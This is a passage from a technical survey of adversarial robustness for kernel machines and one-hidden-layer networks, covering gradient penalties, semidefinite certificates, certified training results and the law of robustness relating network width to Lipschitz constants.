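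The worst perturbation $d$ points along $f$ or directly against it, whichever increases the error. This requires no condition on separability. The same argument gives a worst-case hinge loss of $\max(1 - m_i + \delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H},\, 0)$. Both worst-case losses are convex in $f$, whereas finding the worst perturbation of an input is generally intractable.

To minimise the squared version, Ribeiro and colleagues use the identity

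$$(a + b)^2 = \min_{0 < \eta < 1} \Big( \frac{a^2}{\eta} + \frac{b^2}{1 - \eta} \Big),$$

with $a = |y_i - f(x_i)|$ and $b = \delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$. For fixed values of $\eta$, the problem is kernel ridge regression, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a multiple of $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating each $\eta$ to its best value, $a/(a+b)$. Points that the current function fits closely therefore get larger weights. Each round takes time proportional to $n^3$, and a few rounds are usually enough.

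The closed form is a true upper bound on the worst loss over all inputs whose feature vectors lie within $\delta$ of the original. For a Gaussian kernel, these are the inputs within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{2}{2 - \delta^2}}.$$

The paper's list of kernels has $\delta$ in place of $\delta^2$ here, which appears to be a mistake. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.23 instead of 0.07, so anyone who relied on it would overstate the protection.

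Ribeiro and colleagues also use the method on clean data, where $\delta$ serves only to prevent overfitting. The default $\delta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the noise level. With this default, the method often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

Hein and Andriushchenko instead penalise how fast the scores change with the input. The steepest gradient in a ball, which their certificate uses, is hard to compute, so the penalty adds up the squared gradients of the score differences at the training points alone, for every pair of classes:

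$$\Omega(f) = \frac{2}{K^2} \sum_{j < l} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \nabla (f_j - f_l)(x_i) \big\|_2^2.$$

Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$. Larger margins reduce the loss, and smaller gradients reduce the penalty. Adding the same function to all $K$ scores does not change the loss, the penalty or the decision.

The problem stays convex for a kernel machine because the scores and their gradients at a fixed point are linear in the coefficients $\alpha_{jr}$. The squared length of a linear function is convex, and so is the cross-entropy loss as a function of the scores. Any local minimum is therefore global. However, a small $\Omega$ does not certify robustness, because the gradient may be much larger a short distance from the training points.

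Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this penalty suits robustness better than the RKHS norm, which also penalises higher derivatives. For a Gaussian kernel on the real line, one can write out the norm to see this:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\pi}} \, \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m!\,(4\gamma)^m} \int \big|f^{(m)}(x)\big|^2 dx.$$

The sum contains the squared derivatives of every order. With $\gamma = 1$, a ripple of frequency 6 has 36 times the squared gradient of a ripple with frequency 1 and the same amplitude, but it adds about 6,300 times as much to the squared RKHS norm. The RKHS norm therefore heavily penalizes a classifier that needs some fine detail to fit the data, even if its slopes are modest. Higher derivatives do have some effect on robustness, because they determine how quickly the gradient can grow between a training point and the edge of a ball. $\Omega$ does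 not limit this growth.

The MNIST experiment compared three Gaussian-kernel classifiers, all trained with the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the results for the parameters with the lowest test error. The attack repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the classifier to find a small Euclidean perturbation that changes the decision.

| Penalty | Test error | Average size of successful attack | Average certified radius |
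|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The Cross-Lipschitz classifier had the lowest test error, but it made only four fewer errors on the 10,000 test images than the classifier trained with the RKHS penalty. Its advantage under attack was much larger, since perturbations had to be 63% longer on average to change its decisions. For one handwritten 1, a perturbation of length 1.2 changed the decision under the RKHS penalty. Under the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, the attack needed a perturbation of length 3.5, which produced an image that Hein and Andriushchenko judged to lie between a 1 and an 8.

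The certified radii are much smaller than the attack perturbations, and the order of the two penalties is reversed. For the Cross-Lipschitz classifier, the average attack was about 70 times as long as the average certified radius, so its actual robustness is very uncertain. A better attack might also have found shorter perturbations. The kernel bound is known to be loose when large coefficients cancel. The RKHS norm may discourage such coefficients more strongly than $\Omega$ does, which would explain the reversal, but nobody has tested this. The penalty may not account for the whole difference between the rows, because the search for the best test error covered four kernel widths and could have selected a different width for each row.

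### Approximate adversarial training

Adversarial training of a kernel machine would minimise the worst loss over a ball around each training input. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, proposed an approximate method for this. They start from the problem

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell_i\big(f(x_i + \delta_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2,$$

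where $\ell_i$ is the loss at training point $i$.

#### From the worst loss to a gradient penalty

The method first replaces the loss near each training point with a linear function of the perturbation. The worst case of that function follows from the dual norm, and the objective at each point becomes

$$\ell_i(f(x_i)) + \epsilon\, \big\|\ell_i'(f(x_i))\, \nabla f(x_i)\big\|_q.$$

This approximation can be far too low. For the earlier margin $\tanh(4x)$ at $x = 1$, with the logistic loss and $\epsilon = 1$, the slope is only 0.005, so the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.31. The true value is 0.69, because the perturbation reaches the decision boundary at zero. For twice-differentiable losses and kernels, the error shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$.

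The product of $\ell_i'$ and $\nabla f$ makes the objective non-convex. For two classes, the slope of the logistic loss is at most 1, so Yadav and colleagues replace the penalty with the larger quantity $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_q$. This makes the problem convex again and bounds the linearised loss from above. It does not bound the original worst loss from above, although the paper describes the method as using such a bound. In the tanh example, the new value is still only 0.32.

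For a Gaussian kernel, the RKHS norm could supply what is missing. It limits the second derivative of $f$ in any direction to $2\sqrt3\,\gamma\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$. Under Euclidean perturbations, the worst logistic loss at $x_i$ is therefore at most

$$\ell_i(f(x_i)) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2 + \sqrt3\,\gamma\,\epsilon^2\,\|f\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

All three terms are convex, so training on their sum would minimise a true upper bound. If every pixel could change by $\epsilon$, the last term would grow by a factor of $d$, which is 784 on MNIST. The method of Yadav and colleagues also penalises the squared RKHS norm, but the penalty's coefficient is a tuning parameter and does not guarantee a bound.

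#### Derivative terms and primal-dual steps

If the loss depends only on the scores at the training points, the representer theorem guarantees that the best function is an ordinary weighted sum of kernels centred on those points. The new objective also depends on the gradients there, so the solution needs derivative terms:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i) + \big\langle \beta_i,\, \nabla_{x_i} k(x, x_i) \big\rangle \Big).$$

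This form is exact for the penalised problem. It requires $d + 1$ coefficients per training point instead of one, or about 47 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Adding a small derivative term has almost the same effect as moving the centre of a kernel, since $k(x, x_i + v)$ is close to $k(x, x_i) + \langle v, \nabla_{x_i} k(x, x_i)\rangle$. The classifier can therefore behave as if some of its training points had moved, much as in ordinary adversarial training.

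For perturbations of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel, the penalty is $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$. It equals the largest value of $\langle \nabla f(x_i), \delta_i \rangle$ over all $\delta_i$ with entries between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The algorithm stores a vector $\delta_i$ for each training point and repeats three updates on random batches:

1. It changes $\alpha_i$ to reduce the ordinary logistic loss.
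2. It subtracts a multiple of $\delta_i$ from $\beta_i$, which reduces the gradient term.
3. It adds a multiple of $\nabla f(x_i)$ to $\delta_i$ and clips every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

The first two are primal steps, which lower the objective, and the third is a dual step, which raises it. Rewriting the penalty as a maximum is exact, and the method provably converges if $\lambda$ is positive. However, the update formulas in the paper's main text omit the term for $\lambda$, so an implementation that follows them as printed does not have this guarantee.

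The method is less exact with several classes. Yadav and colleagues bound the penalty by $2\epsilon$ times the largest 1-norm of any single score's gradient. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores sum to zero, so one could instead use $\epsilon$ times the largest 1-norm of $\nabla f_j - \nabla f_{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is now the correct class. This bound is also convex and never larger, and, like Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, it is unaffected by changes that shift all scores equally. To save memory, the method also restricts each training point's derivative coefficients to a rank-one matrix. The set of such matrices is not convex, so the algorithm projects onto it only approximately and may miss the best solution.

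#### Results under attack

Adversarial training made Gaussian kernel classifiers more resistant to attack but lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, the adversarially trained classifier had the lowest such accuracy of 13 models. The next lowest was the same kind of classifier without adversarial training, at about 87%. Adversarial training for ten classes took about a day on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary training.

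The evidence comes only from attacks, and penalising gradients at the training points can hide the gradients that some attacks rely on, so those attacks can fail even if the classifier is not robust. Yadav and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby inputs. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, SPSA was weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained classifier at every radius tested. This is some evidence against hidden gradients, but SPSA used few samples per step and was a fairly weak attack.

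The check did expose a problem with a different model, which uses 50,000 random features to approximate a Laplacian kernel machine. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, its accuracy on KMNIST was 85% under PGD but 30% under SPSA.

### Why shorter length scales and rougher kernels resist attacks

Yadav and colleagues also trained classifiers by kernel ridge regression, without adversarial training, and varied the kernel parameters. They measured accuracy under PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, QMNIST (digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

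- **Length scale:** The length scale $\sigma$ is the distance over which the kernel falls off. For the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks, often with lower clean accuracy. The results for the Gaussian kernel were mixed.
- **Smoothness:** The Matérn family runs from the rough Laplacian kernel to the smooth Gaussian. Rougher kernels did better under attack on three datasets, while Fashion-MNIST showed no clear pattern.
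- **Ridge penalty:** The coefficient of the squared RKHS norm made little difference unless it was large. Large values helped against strong attacks on every dataset except SVHN, but reduced clean accuracy.

The first two findings are puzzling because we would expect the opposite from the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. This constant is $1/\sigma$ for a Gaussian kernel with length scale $\sigma$, so halving the length scale doubles it. For Matérn kernels it grows as the kernel gets rougher, and for the Laplacian kernel it is infinite.

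But the certificate also depends on the RKHS norm of the trained classifier. This norm and the constant can move in opposite directions, as a small example shows. The training points at −1 and 1 have label 1, the point at 0 has label −1, and a classifier with a Gaussian kernel fits the labels exactly. The table gives the linearised certified radius at the training points.

| Length scale | Feature-map constant | RKHS norm | Certified radius | Shortest distance from a training point to the boundary |
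|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 46.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

A wide kernel needs huge coefficients that almost cancel to fit labels that alternate over short distances. At a length scale of 4, the coefficients are about 536, −1,041 and 536. Shortening the length scale to 1 quadruples the feature-map constant but shrinks the norm by a factor of 12, so the certified radius triples. At length scales below 1, the norm hardly falls further and the certified radius shrinks again, although the true distance to the decision boundary keeps growing.

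The shape of the fitted function explains the true distances. With a wide kernel, the function is close to a parabola that crosses zero much nearer to the outer points than to the middle one. With a narrow kernel, the boundary lies almost halfway between neighbouring points with different labels, and the halfway position maximizes the smaller of their two distances to the boundary. A Laplacian kernel puts the boundary exactly halfway at every length scale, even though its feature-map constant is infinite.

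It is unclear whether the same mechanism explains the image results. The experiments on kernel parameters used only PGD. At short length scales, the kernel is almost zero away from the training points, so the scores are nearly flat there and a gradient search can stop early, as happened with the networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked. Some of the measured advantage could therefore come from failed attacks. Certificates based on the exact feature distance, which also work for the Laplacian kernel, would give lower bounds that do not depend on any attack, but Yadav and colleagues did not compute any.

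## Training one-hidden-layer networks with robustness penalties

With a fixed kernel, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation gives a convex training problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. A network also learns its hidden weights, which makes the problem non-convex, and only experiments can show how well a penalty works. Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which measures gradients only at the training points. Raghunathan and colleagues penalised their semidefinite bound, which covers the gradient at every input.

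### Penalising gradients at the training points

Let $\bar f$ be the average of the $K$ scores. Adding up squared gradient differences over all pairs of classes, as the Cross-Lipschitz penalty does, is the same as measuring how far each score's gradient is from the average:

$$\Omega(f) = \frac{2}{nK} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\nabla f_j(x_i) - \nabla \bar f(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

For ten digits, this form takes ten gradient differences per image instead of 45. It also shows that adding the same function to all the scores has no effect, because the function's gradient appears in both $\nabla f_j$ and $\nabla \bar f$ and cancels. Hein and Andriushchenko contrast this with an earlier method that keeps the network's global Lipschitz constant below one. That limit also restricts changes shared by all the scores, which never affect a decision.

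For a network with one hidden layer, let $\bar w_r$ be the average of unit $r$'s output weights over the classes. Then

$$\nabla (f_j - \bar f)(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{U} (w_{jr} - \bar w_r)\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, x \rangle)\, u_r.$$

Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, making the contributions of different units cancel, or making the units flat at the training points. The expanded formula for networks in the 2017 paper is missing a factor of $K$ in one term. With two classes, a unit with the same output weight for both should contribute nothing to the penalty, but the printed formula gives it a negative contribution, so training on that formula would reward large shared weights.

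A small $\Omega$ certifies nothing, as a one-dimensional example shows. The training points are $1$ and $-1$, with different labels, and each unit can have a bias, a constant added to its input. Two ReLU units can produce a margin that equals −1 on the left, rises to 1 with a slope of 20, and is flat on the right. The steep part can be anywhere between the training points. A single unit can also fit both points with $g(x) = \sigma(x + 2) - 2$, which equals $x$ between them. All three networks in the table have a margin of 1 in favour of the correct class at both training points, so they have the same loss.

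| Network | $\Omega$ | Semidefinite bound $S$ | Radius certified by $S$ at $x = 1$ | True distance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, boundary at 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Steep, boundary at 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cross-Lipschitz regularisation gives the two steep networks the same penalty, which is lower than the penalty for the straight line. Penalising $S$ favours the straight line. The margin has to change by 2 over a distance of 2, so no network that fits these values can have a Lipschitz constant below 1. A network that reaches 1 must be linear between the points, which puts the boundary halfway between them. This example exaggerates the problem for a real dataset, where many training points close together leave less room for steep regions between them.

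### Penalising the certificate itself

Any choice of dual variables gives a valid upper bound on $S$, so Raghunathan and colleagues train the dual variables together with the weights. With $W$ for the hidden weights, $V$ for the output weights and $\ell$ for the classification loss, the objective is

$$\min_{W, V, c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \neq l} \mu_{jl} \Big[ D\, \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M_{jl} - \mathrm{diag}(c_{jl})\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{D} \max(c_{jl,k},\, 0) \Big].$$

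The expression in square brackets is four times the dual bound for classes $j$ and $l$, and $\mu_{jl}$ is the weight of that pair in the penalty. The loss is lower when margins are large, and the penalty limits how fast they can shrink as the input is perturbed. A network with 500 hidden units on MNIST has 45 class pairs with 1,285 dual variables each, or about 58,000 in all, compared with 397,000 weights.

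Solving an SDP after every update would be far too slow. The dual form needs only the largest eigenvalue of each matrix and its eigenvector $z$, scaled to length 1. If the largest eigenvalue is unique, one can differentiate it by holding $z$ fixed in $z^\top (M - \mathrm{diag}(c))\, z$. For a positive dual variable $c_k$, the bracket then changes at the rate

$$1 - D z_k^2.$$

The update therefore raises $c_k$ where the eigenvector's squared entry is above the average of $1/D$ and lowers $c_k$ where the squared entry is below it.

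The one-unit straight-line network shows how this tightens the bound. Here $D = 3$, with one entry each for the constant, the pixel and the unit. If all the dual variables are zero, the largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt2$ and the bound is $\tfrac34\sqrt2 \approx 1.06$. The squared entries of the eigenvector are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the update raises the pixel's dual variable. When this variable reaches 1, the largest eigenvalue is also 1 and all three eigenvector entries have the same size. The bound is then $\tfrac14(1 + 3) = 1$, which equals $S$.

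The same eigenvector determines how the penalty changes the weights. Split it into an entry $z_0$ for the constant, a vector $z_t$ for the pixels and an entry $z_{s,r}$ for each hidden unit. With $v$ as the difference in output weights,

$$z^\top M z = 2 \sum_{r=1}^{U} v_r\, (z_0 + z_{s,r})\, \langle u_r, z_t \rangle.$$

The vector $z_t$ acts as a pattern of pixel changes, and $z_0 + z_{s,r}$ acts as the slope of unit $r$. A gradient step on the weights reduces the network's response to this pattern. Changing the weights also changes the eigenvector, so the next step reduces the response to a different pattern.

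When the Lanczos algorithm did not converge to an eigenvector, Raghunathan and colleagues fell back on a full matrix decomposition. To save time, they picked one class at random for each update and used only the nine class pairs that include it. Each pair has a one in five chance of being used, so on average the sampled gradient points in the same direction as the full one.

They first gave every pair of classes the same weight, 0.05, but some pairs limited the certificate much more often than others. They then made each pair's weight proportional to the share of training points for which it was the limiting pair, and updated the shares every 20 epochs (passes through the training data). This version had lower certified error and lower error under PGD. The dual variables from training gave almost the same certified error as solving the SDPs fully, so the researchers could use them to choose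 settings.

### Cross-Lipschitz results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Hein and Andriushchenko compared their penalty with weight decay and dropout on networks with 1,024 softplus units. They tried two learning rates and four regularisation strengths for each method. For each network, they computed the average Euclidean radius certified by Proposition 2.2 and the average size of a successful attack, using the same linearised attack as for kernel machines.

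On MNIST, Cross-Lipschitz networks generally had larger certified radii and took larger perturbations to fool, with a similar or lower test error. For one handwritten 1, changing the decision took a perturbation of length 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The image that fooled the Cross-Lipschitz network lay between a 1 and an 8, so the new decision was reasonable. But on other digits, the attacks on all the networks produced images that still clearly belonged to the original class.

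The results on the other two datasets were mixed:

- **CIFAR-10:** With augmented training data (randomly rotated, cropped, mirrored and recoloured images), the Cross-Lipschitz networks did well in test error and under attack. Their certified radii were not significantly larger than those of the other networks. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a single hidden layer is too simple for this dataset, since all the networks performed poorly.
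- **German traffic signs:** This dataset has 43 classes and about 34,000 training images. Cross-Lipschitz networks resisted attacks better than networks with weight decay. Dropout gave much better test errors and similar resistance to attack, but slightly smaller certified radii than the other two methods.

Data augmentation had little effect on robustness for either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Replacing half of each training batch with adversarial examples improved the certified radii and the resistance to attack. One can combine this method with any of the three regularisers. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty has a clear advantage only on MNIST.

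### Gradient penalties in larger networks

The penalty needs only gradients at the training points, so it can also be used for deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko used it to train a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks on this network had to be two to three times as large as on networks trained with weight decay or dropout, but test error was slightly higher and training took ten times as long. They had no useful lower bound for a network of this depth, so the evidence of robustness came from a single attack that relies on the same gradients the penalty shrinks.

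Most later work penalises the gradient of the loss instead of the gradients of score differences. This idea goes back to Drucker and LeCun's "double backpropagation" in the early 1990s, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived it as a defence. For the cross-entropy loss $L$, the two kinds of gradient are related by

$$\nabla L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla (f_k - f_y),$$

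where $y$ is the correct class and $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$. At a training point that the network classifies confidently, the probabilities of the other classes are tiny, so the loss gradient is small even if the margin is steep. With two classes and a margin of 5, the loss gradient is only 0.7% of the margin's gradient. Multiplying all the scores by a large number can therefore reduce this penalty without moving the decision boundary, whereas it would increase the Cross-Lipschitz penalty.

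In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) state that a classifier is robust if the margin is large, its gradient is small, and a linear approximation is accurate throughout the ball. They replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference, which compares the loss at a training point with the loss a short step away in the direction of the gradient. This let them train a network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under the strongest of several attacks on each image.

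| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

The gradient penalty nearly matched adversarial training at the smaller radius but was almost 13 points worse at the larger one. On ImageNet, perturbations of 8/255 caused a top-5 error of about 96%. Finlay and Oberman also estimated an upper bound on the error from sampled gradients, much as CLEVER does. For the network with the gradient penalty, the estimate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but their own attacks caused an error of 58.7%, so the estimate was not a valid bound.

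Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the choice of activation function strongly affects robustness. They evaluated ImageNet networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which do not use gradients, and allowed changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The residual networks in the table differ only in their activation function. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

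| Network | Accuracy under attack, gradient penalty | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Residual network, GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Residual network, SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |
| Swin transformer | 51.6% | 56.1% |

With ReLUs, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 17%. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so small training steps do not reliably reduce the penalty. Hein and Andriushchenko had avoided this problem by using softplus in their one-hidden-layer networks. Finlay and Oberman had some success with ReLUs, perhaps because their finite difference also measures the loss a short distance away. On the transformer, the gradient penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training and gave slightly higher clean accuracy.

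Newer variants penalise other measures of sensitivity. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a norm of the matrix of all score gradients, which it estimates without constructing the matrix. This penalty improved the clean accuracy and attack resistance of a wide residual network on two image datasets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network if its output changes too much between a training point and a randomly sampled neighbour, and acknowledges that this does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. Deep networks trained with gradient penalties can thus resist strong attacks, but proving their robustness still requires a separate certificate.

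### Training on the semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues used this objective to train a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. Its clean error was 4.2%, and its certified error was 35% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network also resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack, although no attack was used in training. Its error under PGD was 15–16%, not much higher than the 11% of the adversarially trained network, for which the SDP gave no useful guarantee.

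Each certificate was useful only on the network trained for it. The SDP bounded the error at 35% on its own network but at 93% on the one trained with Wong and Kolter's linear-programming (LP) bound, where PGD caused an error of only 22%. The LP bound was 26% on that network and 99% on the SDP-trained one. A bound that is loose in general can therefore become useful if training adapts the network to it. Raghunathan and colleagues explain that a loose upper bound raises the training objective, so training moves away from weights where the bound is loose. Adversarial training can do the opposite, moving toward weights where its lower bound on the worst-case loss is loose. Training for one certificate does little to improve the other, because the LP bound needs few hidden units that can switch on or off within the perturbation ball, while the SDP bound needs a small gradient over the entire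 input space.

Training the network against the certificate still left the certificate somewhat loose. On a sample of 1,000 test images, the later per-input SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues lowered the certified error of the SDP-trained network from 35% to 20%, so at least 15 percentage points of the original figure came from the certificate rather than the network.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact verifier on the SDP-trained network over the full MNIST test set, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. They found that 14.4% of the images were either misclassified or had an adversarial example. They could not certify another 16.5%, mostly because the solver ran out of time. The original SDP had certified 372 of the images on which the solver timed out. Combining the two sets of certificates lowers the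 upper bound on the error from 30.8% to 27.1%.

The SDP-trained network was hard to verify exactly because about 300 of its 500 units could switch between active and inactive when a typical image was perturbed. Tjeng and colleagues also verified an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units, of which only about 55 in total could switch. This took under 4 seconds per image on average, compared with more than 5 minutes for the SDP-trained network. They resolved every test image and found that the error under the best possible attack was exactly 9.7%. The clean error was 4.0%, so this network was slightly more accurate and provably more robust than the SDP-trained one, although it was not trained for a certificate. The second hidden layer may explain part of the difference. A network therefore has to suit a loose bound only if no tighter method can finish in time, which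 is much less likely for small networks than for large ones.

### The price in accuracy

Training for a certificate restricts the network more than training against an attack, which can reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. Tjeng and colleagues verified two small convolutional networks with the same architecture at a perturbation radius of 0.1 per pixel. The adversarially trained network had a clean error of 1.0%, and the one trained on the LP bound had 1.9%. For LP-trained networks of this architecture, clean error rose to 4.2% at a radius of 0.2, 11.4% at 0.3 and 26.1% at 0.4.

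Better training methods have since removed most of this disadvantage on MNIST, but not on harder datasets. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) carefully tuned many methods and compared them on one seven-layer convolutional architecture. The table compares PGD training with MTL-IBP, one of the strongest certified methods.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, MTL-IBP | Attacked accuracy, PGD training | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP |
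|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 78.8% | 72.4% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.7% | 54.3% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 24 points, but the accuracy it guarantees is almost the same as the PGD-trained network's accuracy against known attacks. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any of the PGD-trained networks within about 17 minutes each, so these networks' guaranteed accuracy is unknown and may be much higher than the verifier could prove.

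Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values for each unit from layer to layer, is the loosest common bound, but it often trains the best networks, even though tighter bounds restrict the network less. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that IBP does better than more precise relaxations in both clean and certified accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2021) attributes this to tighter relaxations being hard to minimise by gradient descent, because they can jump or react strongly to small changes in the weights. The pattern has exceptions once every method is well tuned. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a tighter linear relaxation had a certified accuracy one point above that of IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but almost three points below it at 8/255.

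The most successful methods no longer train on a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss under a PGD attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the IBP bound, which overestimates it. This average may be above or below the worst-case loss, so minimising it does not certify robustness. The guarantee comes from running a branch-and-bound verifier on the trained network.

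## How wide a hidden layer must be to fit data smoothly

A narrow network that fits many arbitrary labels has to be steep somewhere. Its global Lipschitz constant therefore can't fall below some minimum, which limits the radius that any certificate based on a global constant can give. A tighter certificate brings the certified radius closer to the true distance to the decision boundary, but it doesn't make the network less steep. A local certificate can still give a larger radius at inputs far from the steep regions.

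### A conjecture about width

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured how large this minimum is. They considered $n$ random training points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label $y_i$ of 1 or −1. A network with $m$ hidden units and a single score $f$ fits these data if $f(x_i) = y_i$ at every training point. According to the conjecture, with high probability every such network satisfies

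$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}},$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is its Lipschitz constant and $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$, $m$ or $d$.

Random labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise them, which takes only about $n/d$ units, or one for every $d$ training points. Smooth functions that fit the data also exist. In high dimension, random points on the sphere are almost perpendicular to one another and more than 1 apart, so a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can pass through all the labels. According to the conjecture, a network with $n/d$ units would have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$, and keeping the constant fixed as $d$ grows would take about $n$ units, $d$ times as many as memorising.

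Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on such data and recorded the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. With $n$ units, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant as the dimension $d$ grew, and with $10n/d$ units it grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. They proved the conjecture when $n$ is about as large as $d$. They also proved a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a bound based on the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

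### Counting smooth functions

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) resolved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a much more general law in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. For any class of functions with $p$ bounded parameters, it gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. A one-hidden-layer network has about $md$ parameters, so the bound is again $\sqrt{n/m}$.

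The proof starts with a single fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. On a high-dimensional sphere, such a function is close to its average almost everywhere. Leaving out constants, it differs from the average by 1 or more on a share of only $e^{-d/L^2}$ of the sphere. Whatever the average is, at least one of the labels 1 and −1 lies that far from it. About half of the training points have this label, so the function fits all of them with a probability of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If the class contains $N$ functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most

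$$N e^{-nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\ln N}$.

A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number $N$ that approximate all the others. Then $\ln N$ is about $p$ times a logarithm, which gives the law.

The law also applies to functions that fit the training data imperfectly, provided their mean squared error on that data is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\varepsilon$. Such functions must still fit part of the noise. The noise level is the average variance of the label for a given input, which is 1 for random labels.

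If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the grid is infinite and the counting argument fails. Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with two hidden layers and huge weights that violate the law, so the law requires a limit on the weights for networks of that depth. They left open whether huge weights could also help a network with one hidden layer.

### Why huge weights do not help with one hidden layer

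In July 2026 the answer came for every activation made of straight pieces, including the ReLU. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture for these activations up to a logarithmic factor. For a ReLU network with inputs from the unit sphere in at least three dimensions, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\ln\big(C (m+1) n d/\varepsilon\big)}},$$

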